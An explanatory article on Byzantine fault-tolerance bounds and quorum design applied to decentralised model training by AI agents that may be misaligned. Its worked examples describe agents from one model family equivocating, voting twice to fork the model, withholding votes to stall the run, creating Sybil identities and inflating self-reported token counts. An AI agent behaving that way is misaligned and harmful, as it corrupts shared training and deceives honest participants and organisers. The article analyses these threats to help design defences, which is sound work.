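# The one-third fault bound in decentralised training among AI agents whose alignment cannot be verified

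## What the one-third bound says and what it assumes

Byzantine agreement is the problem of getting a group of computers to settle on the same value when some of them may fail in any way, including by sending different messages to different members. The best-known result, from 1980, is that a group needs at least 3f + 1 members to tolerate f faulty ones, so fewer than a third can be faulty. Engineers have since applied this one-third bound to aircraft computers, file systems and blockchains.

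The bound also bears on decentralised training, in which many machines under separate control train one machine-learning model together over a network, without a central server that all of them trust. The machines may run AI agents, which are programs built on a language model that plan and act with little supervision. No one can yet prove that such an agent is aligned, meaning that it pursues the aims its developers intended, and several agents in a run may be copies of one model. For example, a run might have twenty agents, with eight built on model family A (all sharing one base model), six on family B and six on family C. A group of twenty can withstand six faulty members, which requires at least 3 × 6 + 1 = 19 members, but not seven, which requires at least 3 × 7 + 1 = 22.

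A participant is one agent or machine with its own identity in the training run, and n is the number of participants. The protocol is the set of rules for who sends what to whom, and when. A participant that departs from the protocol in any way, whether by crashing, lying or colluding, commits a Byzantine fault, and f is the largest number of Byzantine participants the protocol is designed to tolerate. In this literature, an "honest" participant is one that follows the protocol, whatever its motives.

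### One liar among four

The problem came out of work on SIFT, a fault-tolerant computer for aircraft control. Its designers at SRI International had expected simple majority votes among redundant processors to be enough. Lamport later recalled a general belief at the time that a system of three processors could tolerate a fault in one of them. Pease, Shostak and Lamport (1980) proved that belief wrong in *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults*.

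In their setting each processor holds a private value, such as a clock reading, and the processors want to combine these values into one. If all of them work, they can swap readings and take an average. A faulty processor can spoil this by equivocation, which means sending conflicting messages to different participants about the same matter: it reports one time to its left-hand neighbour and another to its right-hand neighbour, and the two compute different averages. Pease and colleagues therefore asked for something that comes before the averaging. Every nonfaulty processor should compute a list with one entry per processor, such that

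1. all nonfaulty processors compute exactly the same list, and
2. the entry for each nonfaulty processor is that processor's true private value.

The entry for a faulty processor can be anything, as long as all honest processors record the same entry. Once their lists match, honest processors that apply the same fixed rule to them, such as an average, a median or a vote, get the same answer.

Two rounds of messages achieve this for four participants if at most one is faulty. Suppose agents 1 to 4 are reporting how many batches of data each has processed, and agent 4 is Byzantine. In the first round, each agent sends its number to all the others. In the second, each agent passes on what it heard to all the others. Each agent now holds three reports about every other agent, one direct and two relayed. If at least two of the three agree, it records that value, and otherwise it records a blank.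 If an expected message doesn't arrive, the agent picks a random value and uses it instead.

Agent 2 records the correct number for agent 1 because agent 1 sent it directly and agent 3 relayed it faithfully, which gives agent 2 two matching reports whatever agent 4 says. Now suppose agent 4 tells agents 1 and 2 that it has processed 70 batches and tells agent 3 that it has processed 90. The three honest agents relay what they heard, so after the second round each holds the reports 70, 70 and 90 and records 70. If agent 4 had sent three different numbers, each would have recorded a blank. Agent 4 can choose what the others record about it, but they will all record the same thing.

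Pease and colleagues extended the procedure to any n ≥ 3f + 1, using f + 1 rounds of relaying ("agent 5 told me that agent 9 told it ..."). Two years later, the same three researchers recast the problem as a story in *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982). A commanding general sends an order to lieutenants, and any of them, including the commander, may be a traitor. All loyal lieutenants must obey the same order, which must be the commander's if the commander is loyal. Their algorithm for unsigned messages sends up to (n − 1)(n − 2)…(n − f − 1) messages to spread one participant's value, or about 254 million for twenty agents and f = 6. Later protocols need far less communication. According to *Partial Synchrony for Free* (2024), the most efficient methods without cryptography, on networks with unpredictable delays, exchange a number of bits that grows with the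 cube of n. These methods still require n ≥ 3f + 1.

### Why 3f participants are too few

Relaying messages stops working when one of three participants lies. The blog Decentralized Thoughts (2019) explains intuitively that if B and C accuse each other without proof, A cannot decide whom to trust. A fourth participant could break the tie.

Lamport and colleagues warned readers to be "very suspicious" of informal reasoning about such algorithms. *Easy Impossibility Proofs for Distributed Consensus Problems* (Fischer, Lynch and Merritt, 1986) gives a short, rigorous proof. *Foundations of Blockchains Lecture #3* (Roughgarden, 2021) explains it for three participants, and the proof works equally well for three groups.

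Suppose a protocol lets one sender broadcast a 0 or a 1 among n ≤ 3f participants, up to f of them Byzantine. Honest participants must all finish with the same value (agreement), and if the sender is honest, that value must be the sender's (validity). We can divide the participants into three groups P, Q and R, each with at least one member and at most f, and place the sender in P. This division is possible only because n ≤ 3f.

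Now set up a thought experiment with two copies of every group, joined in a ring in this order: P, Q, R′, P′, Q′, R, and back to P. Each group has one neighbour of each of the other two kinds, so every machine finds connections where it expects them and can run the protocol's code without noticing anything odd. The sender in P starts with 0 and the sender in P′ starts with 1. The protocol's designer never promised anything about such a ring. But any two neighbouring groups in it see exactly what they would see in a real run whose third group is Byzantine, because the members of that third group could privately simulate the other four groups and forward the resulting messages. The designer's promises do cover those real runs:

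- P and Q could be the honest groups in a run where R is Byzantine. The sender is honest and holds 0, so by validity Q must output 0.
- P′ and R′ could be the honest groups in a run where Q is Byzantine. The sender is honest and holds 1, so R′ must output 1.
- Q and R′ could be the honest groups in a run where P, the sender's group, is Byzantine and shows a 0 to one side and a 1 to the other. By agreement Q and R′ must output the same value.

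The three requirements contradict one another, so no protocol can meet all three, however sophisticated it is or however many rounds it takes.

The limit also applies when only approximate agreement is needed. Lamport and colleagues considered generals who need only attack within ten minutes of one another. If three generals could do this with one traitor among them, they could also reach exact agreement, which the proof has just ruled out. The commander would send one o'clock to mean "attack" and two o'clock to mean "retreat". A lieutenant who settled on a time of 1:10 or earlier would attack, and one who settled on 1:50 or later would retreat. A lieutenant with a time in between would copy the other lieutenant's decision, or retreat if the other had none. Agents that want their copies of a model's weights to match within a small tolerance, instead of bit for bit, therefore face the same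 limit under the same conditions.

### Signatures, and why slow networks cancel their benefit

The ring argument assumes that the Byzantine group can forge messages from honest participants, which it must do to simulate four groups. If every participant signs its messages with a private key, and everyone knows the matching public keys in advance, the Byzantine group cannot forge the signatures and, as Roughgarden explains, the simulation fails.

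Lamport and colleagues built a protocol on this. The commander signs an order, and each lieutenant who receives it adds a signature and passes it on. If the commander signs "attack" for one lieutenant and "retreat" for another, both lieutenants soon hold both orders with the commander's signature on each. They then know that the commander is the traitor, and they apply the same default rule. Three generals can therefore withstand one traitor, and the protocol spreads a single sender's order consistently however many traitors there are. In a vote, where the group has to adopt whatever value all its honest members started with, the honest members must outnumber the Byzantine ones, so n must be at least 2f + 1. For twenty agents, that would raise the maximum f from six to nine.

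This gain depends on a synchronous network, one with a known limit on how long a message can take. A lieutenant has to know when to stop waiting for a conflicting order. Lamport and colleagues use time-outs for this, which require a maximum message delay and clocks that stay close together. Machines that cooperate over the internet have no such guarantee. Dwork, Lynch and Stockmeyer (1988) pointed out in *Consensus in the Presence of Partial Synchrony* that if the designers set the limit too low, the protocol may soon count every processor as faulty. Castro and Liskov (1999) noted in *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance* that an attacker can also exploit the limit by delaying honest machines until the others expel them, which is generally easier than taking control of one.

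With no assumptions about message delay, no deterministic protocol can guarantee agreement if even one participant may crash. Dwork and colleagues proposed a middle course called partial synchrony. Messages may at first be delayed without any known limit, but after some moment that nobody can identify in advance, they arrive within a fixed bound. In a variant, a bound holds throughout but nobody knows its size. Roughgarden (2021), in *Foundations of Blockchains Lectures #6*, recommends partial synchrony as the model for internet-scale protocols, because outages and attacks of unexpected length happen but eventually end. The usual goal is that honest participants never reach conflicting decisions, even during an outage, and that they reach a decision some time after it ends.

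Under partial synchrony the one-third bound returns, and signatures no longer relax it. If the organiser wants to tolerate f = 8 faults, so that all of family A could turn Byzantine, the system needs 25 participants. The three families can serve as the three groups in a proof that 20 agents are too few. The agents must decide whether to keep the latest checkpoint (a saved copy of the model's weights) or roll back to the previous one. The proof uses three possible runs.

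In the first run, the agents of A and B all want to keep the checkpoint, and the six agents of C have crashed. A and B cannot wait indefinitely for C, which may never answer, so they eventually decide to keep the checkpoint. In the second run, A and C all want to roll back and B has crashed, so A and C eventually roll back. In the third run, nobody has crashed, B wants to keep the checkpoint, C wants to roll back, and the network is delaying all messages between them. The eight agents of A are Byzantine. They behave towards B as they did in the first run and towards C as they did in the second. B cannot tell this run from the first, so it keeps the checkpoint. C rolls back because it cannot tell this run from the second, which leaves the honest agents training two different models.

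Signatures are no defence here because the agents of A signed everything with their own keys and forged nothing. Decentralized Thoughts adds that the result holds even if the adversary must choose which agents to corrupt before the run begins. Roughgarden stresses that the two one-third results have completely different causes. On a synchronous network, the bound comes from forged messages, and signatures remove it. Under partial synchrony, it arises because participants cannot tell whether another participant is silent or just slow.

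### Quorums

Protocols that achieve the bound count votes. A quorum is a set of participants whose matching votes suffice to decide, and q is its size. Up to f participants may never answer, so a protocol that requires more than n − f votes can wait forever. Any two quorums that decide the same question must also share at least one honest participant. An honest participant votes only once on a question, so the two quorums cannot decide it differently. Two sets of size q drawn from n participants share at least 2q − n members. Up to f of these may be Byzantine, so 2q − n must be at least f + 1. Substituting the largest allowed q, which is n − f, gives n − 2f ≥ f + 1, or n ≥ 3f + 1.

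With exactly n = 3f + 1 participants, the quorum size q is 2f + 1. Any two quorums then share at least 2(2f + 1) − (3f + 1) = f + 1 members, at least one of whom is honest. Castro and Liskov put this arithmetic into practice in PBFT, a protocol that ran a replicated file system only 3% slower than the standard unreplicated one.

For the twenty agents with f = 6, a quorum is fourteen. Any two quorums share at least eight agents, of whom at most six are Byzantine, so at least two are honest and will not vote for conflicting decisions. But if all eight agents of family A are Byzantine, "keep" and "roll back" can both reach a quorum, because A and B together have fourteen votes, as do A and C, and the only agents in both quorums are the eight from A. B and C will discover that A's agents voted twice when they compare signed votes, but by then each side has already acted on its decision.

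### Crash faults cost less

Many of the extra participants are needed only because faulty ones may lie. A participant with a crash fault follows the protocol until it stops, and then stays silent. Dwork and colleagues proved that under partial synchrony a group can withstand f crashes if and only if n ≥ 2f + 1. The same counting shows that 2f + 1 participants are enough, since any two quorums need to share only one member, and that member will not equivocate. With 2f or fewer, the participants can be split into two groups of at most f. Either group could have crashed entirely, so each has to be ready to decide without the other, and a slow network can then lead them to opposite decisions. Their results for the smallest workable group are as follows.

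| Type of fault | Synchronous network | Partial synchrony | Largest f for 20 agents under partial synchrony |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash | any number of faults | n ≥ 2f + 1 | 9 |
| Byzantine, with signatures | any number of faults, when one sender broadcasts | n ≥ 3f + 1 | 6 |
| Byzantine, without signatures | n ≥ 3f + 1 | n ≥ 3f + 1 | 6 |

An organiser who could be sure that agents only ever crash could tolerate three more faults. But hardware errors alone make it hard to be sure. *Real Life Is Uncertain. Consensus Should Be Too!* (2026) cites defective processor cores at Google and Facebook that corrupted computations, and classes such errors as Byzantine even though nobody intended them. There is even less reason to rule out false messages from agents whose aims no one can verify.

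### What the theorem assumes about faults

The positive half of the bound is a conditional statement. If at most f participants depart from the protocol, and all the others follow it, then the honest ones agree, whatever the f do. Its assumptions are these:

- **A cap.** No more than f participants are Byzantine. The theorem gives no reason to believe this for any particular group.
- **Fixed identities.** Everyone knows who the participants are, and a receiver can tell who sent a message. An operator who could enrol new participants at will could push its own share past one third.
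- **A specification.** There has to be a definite fact about what a participant should have sent, since a fault is a departure from it. PBFT, for example, requires every replica to be deterministic, so that the same request in the same state always has the same correct result.
- **Correct behaviour by everyone else.** Every participant outside the faulty set does what the protocol tells it to do.

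The bound also assumes the network conditions from the earlier parts of the argument, including enough links between participants. Fischer and colleagues showed that, without signatures, tolerating f faults requires a connectivity of at least 2f + 1, so removing any 2f participants leaves the rest of the network connected.

The theorem does not assume that faults are independent. Its proofs cover every possible set of up to f faulty participants and every possible behaviour by them, including coordinated behaviour. Lamport and colleagues let traitors forge one another's signatures expressly to permit collusion. If all six agents of family B fail at the same instant, for the same reason and in the same way, a protocol with f = 6 withstands those six faults. Many writers nevertheless list independence as an assumption. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026), a proposal for certifying decisions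 by votes among language models, states that "Classical Byzantine Fault Tolerance (BFT) assumes independent node failures", and *Post-Deterministic Distributed Systems* (2026) says nearly the same about traditional consensus. Both misdescribe the theorem, although they are right that models with shared training data or prompts tend to make the same mistakes.

Independence comes in at a separate step, when someone has to argue that the number of faults will stay within f. Castro and Liskov wrote "We assume independent node failures" and, in the same description of their system, allowed for an adversary that can coordinate the faulty nodes. The two statements are compatible because the protocol can handle coordination among nodes that are already faulty, but not a single break-in that makes too many nodes faulty at once. To guard against such a break-in, they recommended giving each machine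 a different implementation, operating system, root password and administrator. *Real Life Is Uncertain* calls independence an implicit assumption of protocols that cap the faults at f, though it would be more exact to attribute the assumption to whoever chose f.

An example with invented but plausible numbers shows how much correlation between failures matters. Suppose each of the twenty agents has a 5% chance of being faulty in a given run. If the agents fail independently, the chance of more than six faults is about 1 in 30,000. Now suppose instead that each family fails as a block, with a 5% chance and independently of the other families. The expected number of faults is still one, but more than six agents are faulty whenever A fails, or B and C both do. The chance of that is about 5.2%, roughly 1,500 times higher. The theorem is true in both cases, but its condition that at most f =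 6 agents are faulty is much harder to justify in the second. Designers can respond by replacing f with a list of fail-prone sets, which are sets of participants that they assume may all fail together.

The theorem does not require identifying the faulty participants either. Pease and colleagues noted that their algorithm "need not reveal which processors are faulty", and in the four-agent example agents 1, 2 and 3 can agree on what to record for agent 4 without working out who lied. Some faults do not show in a node's behaviour. *GeoShield* (2025), a system for detecting Byzantine faults in real-time control networks, counts a node as correct if its visible behaviour matches its expected function. Detecting a compromised node that acts correctly then requires a trusted way to inspect its internal state. The paper treats such a node as harmless, on the grounds that it does only what a correct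 node would do.

That reasoning is valid only for what the specification covers. If it covers the form and timing of messages but not the quality of their content, an agent can comply fully while proposing or voting for a harmful change to the model. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (He and Yu, 2026) therefore treats protocol compliance and sound judgement as separate properties, and *The Honest Quorum Problem* (2026) relies on quorum counting only after setting a limit on how much support a single wrong answer can attract. Lamport and colleagues had described the same limitation in hardware. If a faulty radar supplies a meaningless reading, they wrote, a solution to their problem can guarantee only that every processor uses the same reading.

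## Deciding which parts of a training run need agreement

The decisions in a training run differ in how closely the participants have to match. Everyone needs exactly the same list of members, for example, but copies of the model can often differ slightly without harm. How the participants divide the work determines which decisions come up.

### Three ways to divide the work

In ordinary large-scale training, thousands of processors in one place exchange gradients (the adjustments each has calculated for the model's weights) at every step. The internet is too slow for this. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates that training a model the size of DeepSeek v3, with 671 billion parameters, this way would take 5,000 years over home connections that upload 60 megabits per second.

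Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, cut the traffic by letting participants train alone for long stretches. Each round has four steps:

1. Every participant starts from the same copy of the model.
2. It trains that copy on its own share of the data for H steps, where H is typically 500.
3. It subtracts its new weights from the starting weights and submits the difference as its update.
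4. The run averages the updates and applies the average to the shared copy, which becomes the starting point for the next round.

With k participants, starting weights θ and local results θ₁ to θₖ, the average is Δ = (1/k) Σ (θ − θᵢ). The method applies Δ with momentum, carrying part of the earlier averages forward. Participants therefore need the same momentum values as well as the same weights to reach the same next model, and a bad update can keep affecting later rounds.

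Douillard and colleagues tested the method with eight participants and a model of 150 million parameters. It reached a perplexity of 15.02 (a measure of how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better). A run with the same computation and data that exchanged gradients at every step reached 15.30. Stretching the interval between averages from 50 steps to 1,000 raised perplexity by only 2.9%. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) attributes the worse results at longer intervals to the copies drifting further apart before each average.

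In INTELLECT-1, which trained a 10-billion-parameter model this way, participants worked separately for about 38 minutes and then spent 7 minutes synchronising. Epoch AI estimated in December 2025 that the largest completed runs of this kind had used about a thousandth of the computation used to train the largest models. A bigger run, Covenant-72B, was still in progress.

*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), from Google DeepMind and Google Research, uses a central synchroniser to average the participants' updates. The synchroniser waits until at least K participants have reported and leaves out the rest. The paper calls K a minimum quorum, but nobody votes and the reports need not match. The threshold only keeps crashed or slow machines from holding up the others, and the experiments simulated hardware failures. The synchroniser also weights each participant by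 the square of the number of tokens (pieces of text) it has processed, divided by its number of steps, and both numbers are self-reported. A participant could therefore quadruple its weight by doubling its reported token count, which would be a serious problem among strangers but is a minor one where one company owns all the machines.

Other designs have no centre. *NoLoCo* (2025) uses no global average, so the copies of the model never match exactly. Their weights drifted apart early in training, while the learning rate was rising, and moved closer again as it fell. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) also replaces exact synchronisation with mixing among participants, which tolerates delays and lost connections better.

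A second way to divide the work is to split the model. Each participant holds one stage, a block of consecutive layers, and passes its results to a participant that holds the next stage. Several participants hold copies of the same stage and average their updates. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (Long, Hewa Koneputugodage and colleagues, 2026) assigns participants to stages at random and assumes that a majority are honest. An honest majority is a weaker condition than the one-third bound requires. Among twenty agents, it allows nine Byzantine ones, while the group can withstand only six under partial synchrony.

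Splitting the model also creates small groups. Suppose twenty agents hold five stages, four agents to a stage, and the agents at each stage decide among themselves which updates to accept. A group of four can withstand one Byzantine member. If six of the twenty are Byzantine, at least one stage has two or more of them, so that stage exceeds the bound even though the run as a whole is within it. The organiser can avoid this by having all twenty agents vote on every stage's list of accepted updates.

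Somebody must also decide who joins which stage. In *Go With The Flow* (Blagoev, Cox and colleagues, 2025), an elected leader decides. Newcomers state their capacity, and the leader sends those with the most capacity to the busiest stages. The system recovers from participants that crash or leave mid-step, but a newcomer that overstates its capacity would get priority.

The third arrangement applies to reinforcement learning. A model produces many sample answers, a program scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. Producing the answers takes much of the computing time, and outside participants can do it without computing updates. In *INTELLECT-2* (2025), which Epoch AI called the largest decentralised run of this type, more than 800 machines contributed answers to train a 32-billion-parameter model. Participants in such runs often use a version of the model that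 is two to five steps old, so they can disagree briefly about which version is the latest, but the machines that compute the updates still need a definite current version.

### Runs in which the participants are AI agents

In all three arrangements, a participant can be a fixed program written by the organiser, but AI agents can also choose what to try. Early in 2026 the researcher Andrej Karpathy released autoresearch, in which a single agent repeatedly edits a training script, trains a small language model with it and measures the result. Others soon connected many such agents.

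*Autoresearch_at_home* (austinbaggio, 2026) announced one of these projects, autoresearch@home, on 11 March. An agent reads the best result so far, edits the training script to try a change, runs it on its owner's graphics processor and publishes the outcome. Each experiment trains a separate small model for five minutes. If the model's validation loss (its prediction error on text held back from training) is the lowest so far, the script becomes the baseline for every other agent. The agents share scripts and results through a common memory, but they do not average weights.

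The announcement described the aim as proving that agents work better when they can build on one another's results. Proof would need a comparison with the same number of agents working separately, and the announcement reports none. BestHub's *630‑Line Autoresearch Generates 81 Agents*, a second-hand summary, reports more than 80 agents and 2,000 experiments within four days. One agent ran 100 experiments with different random seeds, the numbers that fix the random choices in a training run. Results varied by about 0.002 bits per byte, the project's unit of loss. The summary lists improvements of 0.007 from smaller batches and about 0.004 from different starting weights, but warns that many of the reported gains may be noise.

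Hyperspace runs a peer-to-peer network in which agents broadcast each result and read what others have found before choosing their next experiment, according to the project's GitHub page, *AGI* (2026). When one agent found that Kaiming initialisation, a method of setting the starting weights, improved its results, 23 others adopted it within hours. False reports could spread through such a network just as quickly.

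In March 2026, Hyperspace listed joint training with DiLoCo as a feature but reported no joint run. By late April, it reported that 32 anonymous machines had "collaboratively trained a language model in 24 hours". Its list of releases describes the training as LoRA fine-tuning, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. This keeps the exchange small, at 28 kilobytes per round after compression. Hyperspace gives no loss for the finished model, so its account is evidence that the machines exchanged updates, but not that the model improved, or improved more than it would have on one machine.

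Hyperspace's other numbers need similar caution. It reports that 35 agents ran 333 experiments in one night, but the results table lists 564 runs for a single agent. In March the page included a sample snapshot of the network with 67 agents and 1,369 experiments. A month later the sample had 660 agents and 27,247 experiments but the same timestamp, and its itemised counts still added up to 1,382.

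Both projects are easy to join. A person joins autoresearch@home by confirming an email address, and Hyperspace creates an agent instantly in a web browser. Someone who wanted a third of the identities could create them, so neither project could justify a particular f without some further limit on who gets a vote.

### What each kind of decision requires

The table lists the main decisions in a run, with the bounds that apply on a partially synchronous network such as the internet.

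| Decision | Match needed | Fault bound | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is a member | Exact | n ≥ 3f + 1 | All begin with the same list, and nobody can create identities freely |
| Which checkpoint is current | Exact | n ≥ 3f + 1 | The checkpoint includes the momentum values |
| Which updates the run has accepted | Exact | n ≥ 3f + 1 | Members can obtain every accepted update |
| The averaged update, if members mix values directly | Close | n ≥ 3f + 1 | The result must lie within the range of the honest members' values |
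| Whether a reported loss is true | One recomputation | Any number of false reporters | Script, data and seed are public, and the comparison allows for hardware noise |

Membership needs exact agreement because every other threshold depends on it. An agent that counts 20 members will accept 14 votes as a quorum, while one that counts 25 will wait for 17. If two of the 20 leave and the other 18 agree to the change, the group can withstand only five faults.

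Agents must agree exactly on the current checkpoint because each update is a change to a particular set of weights. To compare checkpoints without sending the whole file, they can vote on a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any bit of the file changes. Computers round the results of arithmetic, so two honest agents that add the same updates in a different order can get slightly different weights and completely different hashes. The protocol should fix the order of addition, or have one agent compute the new checkpoint and the others check that it is close enough to their own before voting for its hash.

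Once the agents agree on the list of accepted updates, they don't need a separate vote on the average, because any agent with the updates can calculate it. If honest agents vote for an update only after downloading it, any quorum of fourteen includes at least eight honest agents that hold a copy.

Designs without a common list, such as NoLoCo, only need the copies to stay close. The result must also fall within the range of the honest values, because otherwise every agent could stay close by setting its update to zero. The one-third bound applies to this weaker goal as well, as the argument about generals with approximate attack times showed. Because it needs only a looser match, *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* keeps training through delays that would stall an exact exchange. But a plain average offers no protection against Byzantine members, because one of them can send very high values to some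 agents and very low values to others. Keeping the honest copies close then requires a robust aggregation rule, which limits the influence of extreme values.

Agents don't need to vote on a reported loss, because anyone with the script, the data and the seed can check it. An agent that reruns the experiment itself doesn't have to trust anyone, even if all the others are lying. If it relies on other agents' reruns instead, it should wait for f + 1 matching reports, so that at least one comes from an honest agent. In a group of twenty, that means seven reports. A shared leaderboard of checked results needs no vote either. Hyperspace keeps its leaderboard in a data structure whose copies merge to the same result in whatever order the entries arrive. Two agents may briefly work from different baselines, but at worst this wastes some effort.

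Prime Intellect, the company behind INTELLECT-2, notes that rerunning a training recipe with the same seed still changes the loss slightly, because graphics processors are not deterministic. Checking a result by recomputation therefore requires a tolerance. One rerun can expose an invented record, but it cannot show that a new script beats the old one if the gain is smaller than the variation between seeds. If the 0.002 measured in autoresearch@home is a standard deviation, confirming a gain of 0.001 at two standard errors takes about 32 runs of each script, or more than five hours of five-minute experiments.

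Some choices can't be checked by recomputing a number. In *GitSwarm* (2026), agents work from a shared repository and nominate the final solution when no reliable score exists. Hyperspace's agents grade one another's research papers from 1 to 10, and papers that score 8 or more inspire the next round of experiments. A quorum can ensure that everyone adopts the same solution or grade, but the quality of that choice depends on the voters' judgement.

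### Seven equivocators among twenty agents

Suppose the twenty agents from families A, B and C train with DiLoCo and vote on a new checkpoint after each round, with f = 6 and a quorum of q = 14. As long as no more than six agents are Byzantine, the honest agents can reach a quorum on their own, and two conflicting checkpoints cannot both reach one.

Suppose seven of family A's agents are Byzantine, and one of them is assigned to propose the next checkpoint. It sends checkpoint X to B's six agents and A's one honest agent, and checkpoint Y to C's six agents. Each honest agent votes for the checkpoint it received. The seven Byzantine agents equivocate by voting for both. X has 7 + 7 = 14 votes and Y has 6 + 7 = 13.

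X passes and Y falls one vote short, so the honest agents do not split. This depends on having one agent more than the nineteen that the bound requires for f = 6, because the twentieth adds one to the overlap between quorums. In a group of nineteen with a quorum of thirteen, the twelve honest agents could divide six and six, and the same seven equivocators could get both checkpoints passed.

With twenty agents, the seven Byzantine agents can still stop the run. Even if all thirteen honest agents vote for the same checkpoint, they need one more vote, which the Byzantine agents can withhold indefinitely.

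If the organiser responds to the stall by lowering the quorum to thirteen, so that the honest agents can decide by themselves, X and Y both pass. B and the honest agent of A continue from X while C continues from Y, and the equivocators can keep voting on both sides. The copies in NoLoCo keep mixing and come back together, but nothing makes these two models converge. If the agents reject updates that start from the other side's checkpoint, the two sides stop exchanging work, and if they accept them, they apply changes calculated for different weights.

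Even after the organiser identifies the equivocators from their signed votes, it has to discard one of the two branches. At INTELLECT-1's pace of about 45 minutes per round, a ten-round split wastes about seven and a half hours of work by each of the six or seven honest agents on the discarded branch. To tolerate seven Byzantine agents without stalling or splitting, the run needs 22 participants and a quorum of fifteen, and both new participants have to be honest.

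## Counting faults when participants are copies of one model

Setting f = 6 for twenty agents means predicting that at most six will be faulty in the same run. To judge that prediction, the organiser has to work out which agents could fail together. The membership list doesn't help much, because it contains only identities, the names or keys agents use to sign their messages.

### Identities, owners and models

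In a Sybil attack, one operator registers many identities. Suppose twenty honest agents have joined an open run and a newcomer adds ten identities, which in a project like autoresearch@home requires only ten email addresses. The run now has thirty members and can withstand at most nine faulty ones, but the newcomer controls ten.

Open networks usually respond by tying influence to a scarce resource. *Symmetry all the way down* (Amores-Sesar, Cachin and colleagues, 2026) gives computing power and capital as examples. Each participant's vote is weighted in proportion to the computation it performs or the money it deposits (its stake), so splitting one deposit among ten identities gains no extra influence. The Byzantine participants must then hold less than a third of the total weight.

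These limits are measured in machines or money. Suppose eight strangers each buy a graphics processor, deposit the same stake and download model A. This isn't a Sybil attack, because each agent has a separate owner, machine and deposit. But if training left a flaw in A, all eight agents have it. Agents running different models can also fail together. If a company runs one agent from each of three model families, one stolen password could turn all three Byzantine.

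Agents can also share a source of information. He and Yu point out that three different models reading the same corrupted data stream can all make the same mistake, and conclude that "Agent identity is not a failure boundary." In a training run, the shared source might be a server that reports every agent's validation loss, or a software package that every agent installs. The organiser therefore needs to know at least who operates each agent, which base model it uses and what it relies on for evidence.

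### The chance of more than six faults

The earlier example, in which every agent had a 5% chance of being faulty, extends to other mixes of models. Each model now has a 5% chance of being misaligned, independently of the others, and every copy of a misaligned model is Byzantine. The 5% is only illustrative, since nobody has measured this probability. Counting every misaligned agent as Byzantine is cautious, because some would follow the protocol.

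For twenty different models, the earlier figure of about 1 in 30,000 is the sum of 20!/(k!(20 − k)!) × 0.05ᵏ × 0.95²⁰⁻ᵏ for k from 7 to 20. The first term is 77,520 × 0.05⁷ × 0.95¹³, or about 0.0031%, and the remaining terms bring the total to 0.0034%. If all twenty are copies of one model, the chance is 5%.

The 5.2% for families A, B and C is the sum of the 5% chance that A fails and the 0.24% chance (0.95 × 0.05 × 0.05) that A is sound but B and C both fail. With four families of five, at least two families must fail to exceed the bound. The chance of that is 1 − 0.95⁴ − 4 × 0.05 × 0.95³ = 1.4%, where the two subtracted terms are the chance that no family fails and the chance that exactly one does.

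| Models behind the twenty agents | What causes more than six faults | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Twenty different models | Any seven fail | 0.0034% |
| Ten families of two | Any four families fail | 0.10% |
| Six families of three and one of two | Any three families fail | 0.38% |
| Four families of five | Any two families fail | 1.4% |
| One model | That model fails | 5.0% |
| Families of 8, 6 and 6 | A fails, or B and C both fail | 5.2% |
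| Families of 7, 7 and 6 | Either family of seven fails | 9.8% |

Twenty agents split as evenly as possible among three model families (7/7/6) are nearly twice as likely to exceed the limit as twenty copies of a single model, because the failure of either family of seven is enough to exceed it. However, thirteen honest agents remain if one family of seven fails, while none remain if the single model fails.

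The table assumes that different models fail independently, but even a small shared cause of failure can greatly increase the risk. Suppose the twenty agents use twenty different models but all rely on one data server. Each agent still has a 5% chance of being faulty, but one percentage point of that now comes from the chance that the server is corrupted, which would make all twenty faulty. The chance of more than six faults rises about 300-fold, from 0.0034% to about 1%. For four families of five agents, the same shared server raises the chance from 1.4% to 1.9%.

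He and Yu express this effect as a sum of two covariances (a covariance measures how far two quantities vary together). Let Fᵢ be 1 if agent i fails and 0 otherwise, and let Z be 1 if the shared cause occurs. Then

Cov(Fᵢ, Fⱼ) = E[Cov(Fᵢ, Fⱼ | Z)] + Cov(E[Fᵢ | Z], E[Fⱼ | Z]).

The first term is the dependence that remains once the server's state is known, which is zero in this example. The second term is positive because a corrupted server makes both agents more likely to fail. He and Yu also prove that a group of any size can still depend on a single cause, so enlarging the group does not by itself protect it.

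### Fail-prone sets

A single number f treats every group of six agents as equally able to fail. A designer who knows which agents share a model or an operator can be more specific and list the fail-prone sets. Cachin and Tackmann (2019), in *Asymmetric Distributed Trust*, set out the theory, which they credit to earlier work by Malkhi and Reiter. The designer assumes that all the faulty agents in any run belong to one of the listed sets, and chooses quorums that meet two conditions:

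- **Consistency.** For any two quorums and any fail-prone set, the quorums share at least one agent outside that set.
- **Availability.** For every fail-prone set, some quorum contains none of its members.

Such quorums exist if and only if no three fail-prone sets together cover all the participants, which is called the Q3 condition. To see why it is necessary, suppose three sets F₁, F₂ and F₃ cover everyone. Availability requires one quorum with nobody from F₁ and another with nobody from F₂. Any agent in both quorums is outside F₁ and F₂, so it must belong to F₃. If F₃ is the set that fails, the two quorums share no honest agent and can reach conflicting decisions.

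If no three fail-prone sets together cover all the agents, a condition called Q3, the designer can make a quorum of all the agents outside any one fail-prone set. Two quorums that leave out the sets F₁ and F₂ share every agent outside both sets, and at least one of those agents is also outside any third fail-prone set F₃. The one-third bound is the special case in which the fail-prone sets are all the groups of f agents. Three such groups cover at most 3f agents, so Q3 holds exactly when the total number of agents, n, is greater than 3f.

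The run with families A, B and C violates Q3 if any one family might fail as a block. The three families are then three fail-prone sets that together cover every participant, so no choice of quorums can work. Adding copies to the families doesn't help, since families of 800, 600 and 600 have the same problem. Tolerating the failure of any one family requires at least four families.

With four families, Q3 holds whatever their sizes, because any three leave the fourth uncovered. The sizes could be 17, 1, 1 and 1, with a quorum being all the members of any three families. The three single agents could then continue without the other seventeen. This is consistent with the one-third bound, which is about withstanding every possible group of f faults, because this design withstands only the groups on its list. If two of the single agents were Byzantine, they could split the run, because they might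 be the only members two quorums share.

A realistic list should also allow for some unrelated faults. Suppose there are four families of five agents, and one whole family might fail along with one agent from another family. Each fail-prone set has six members, so three sets cover at most eighteen of the twenty agents, and Q3 holds. The usual quorum of fourteen votes is enough here because it withstands any six faults.

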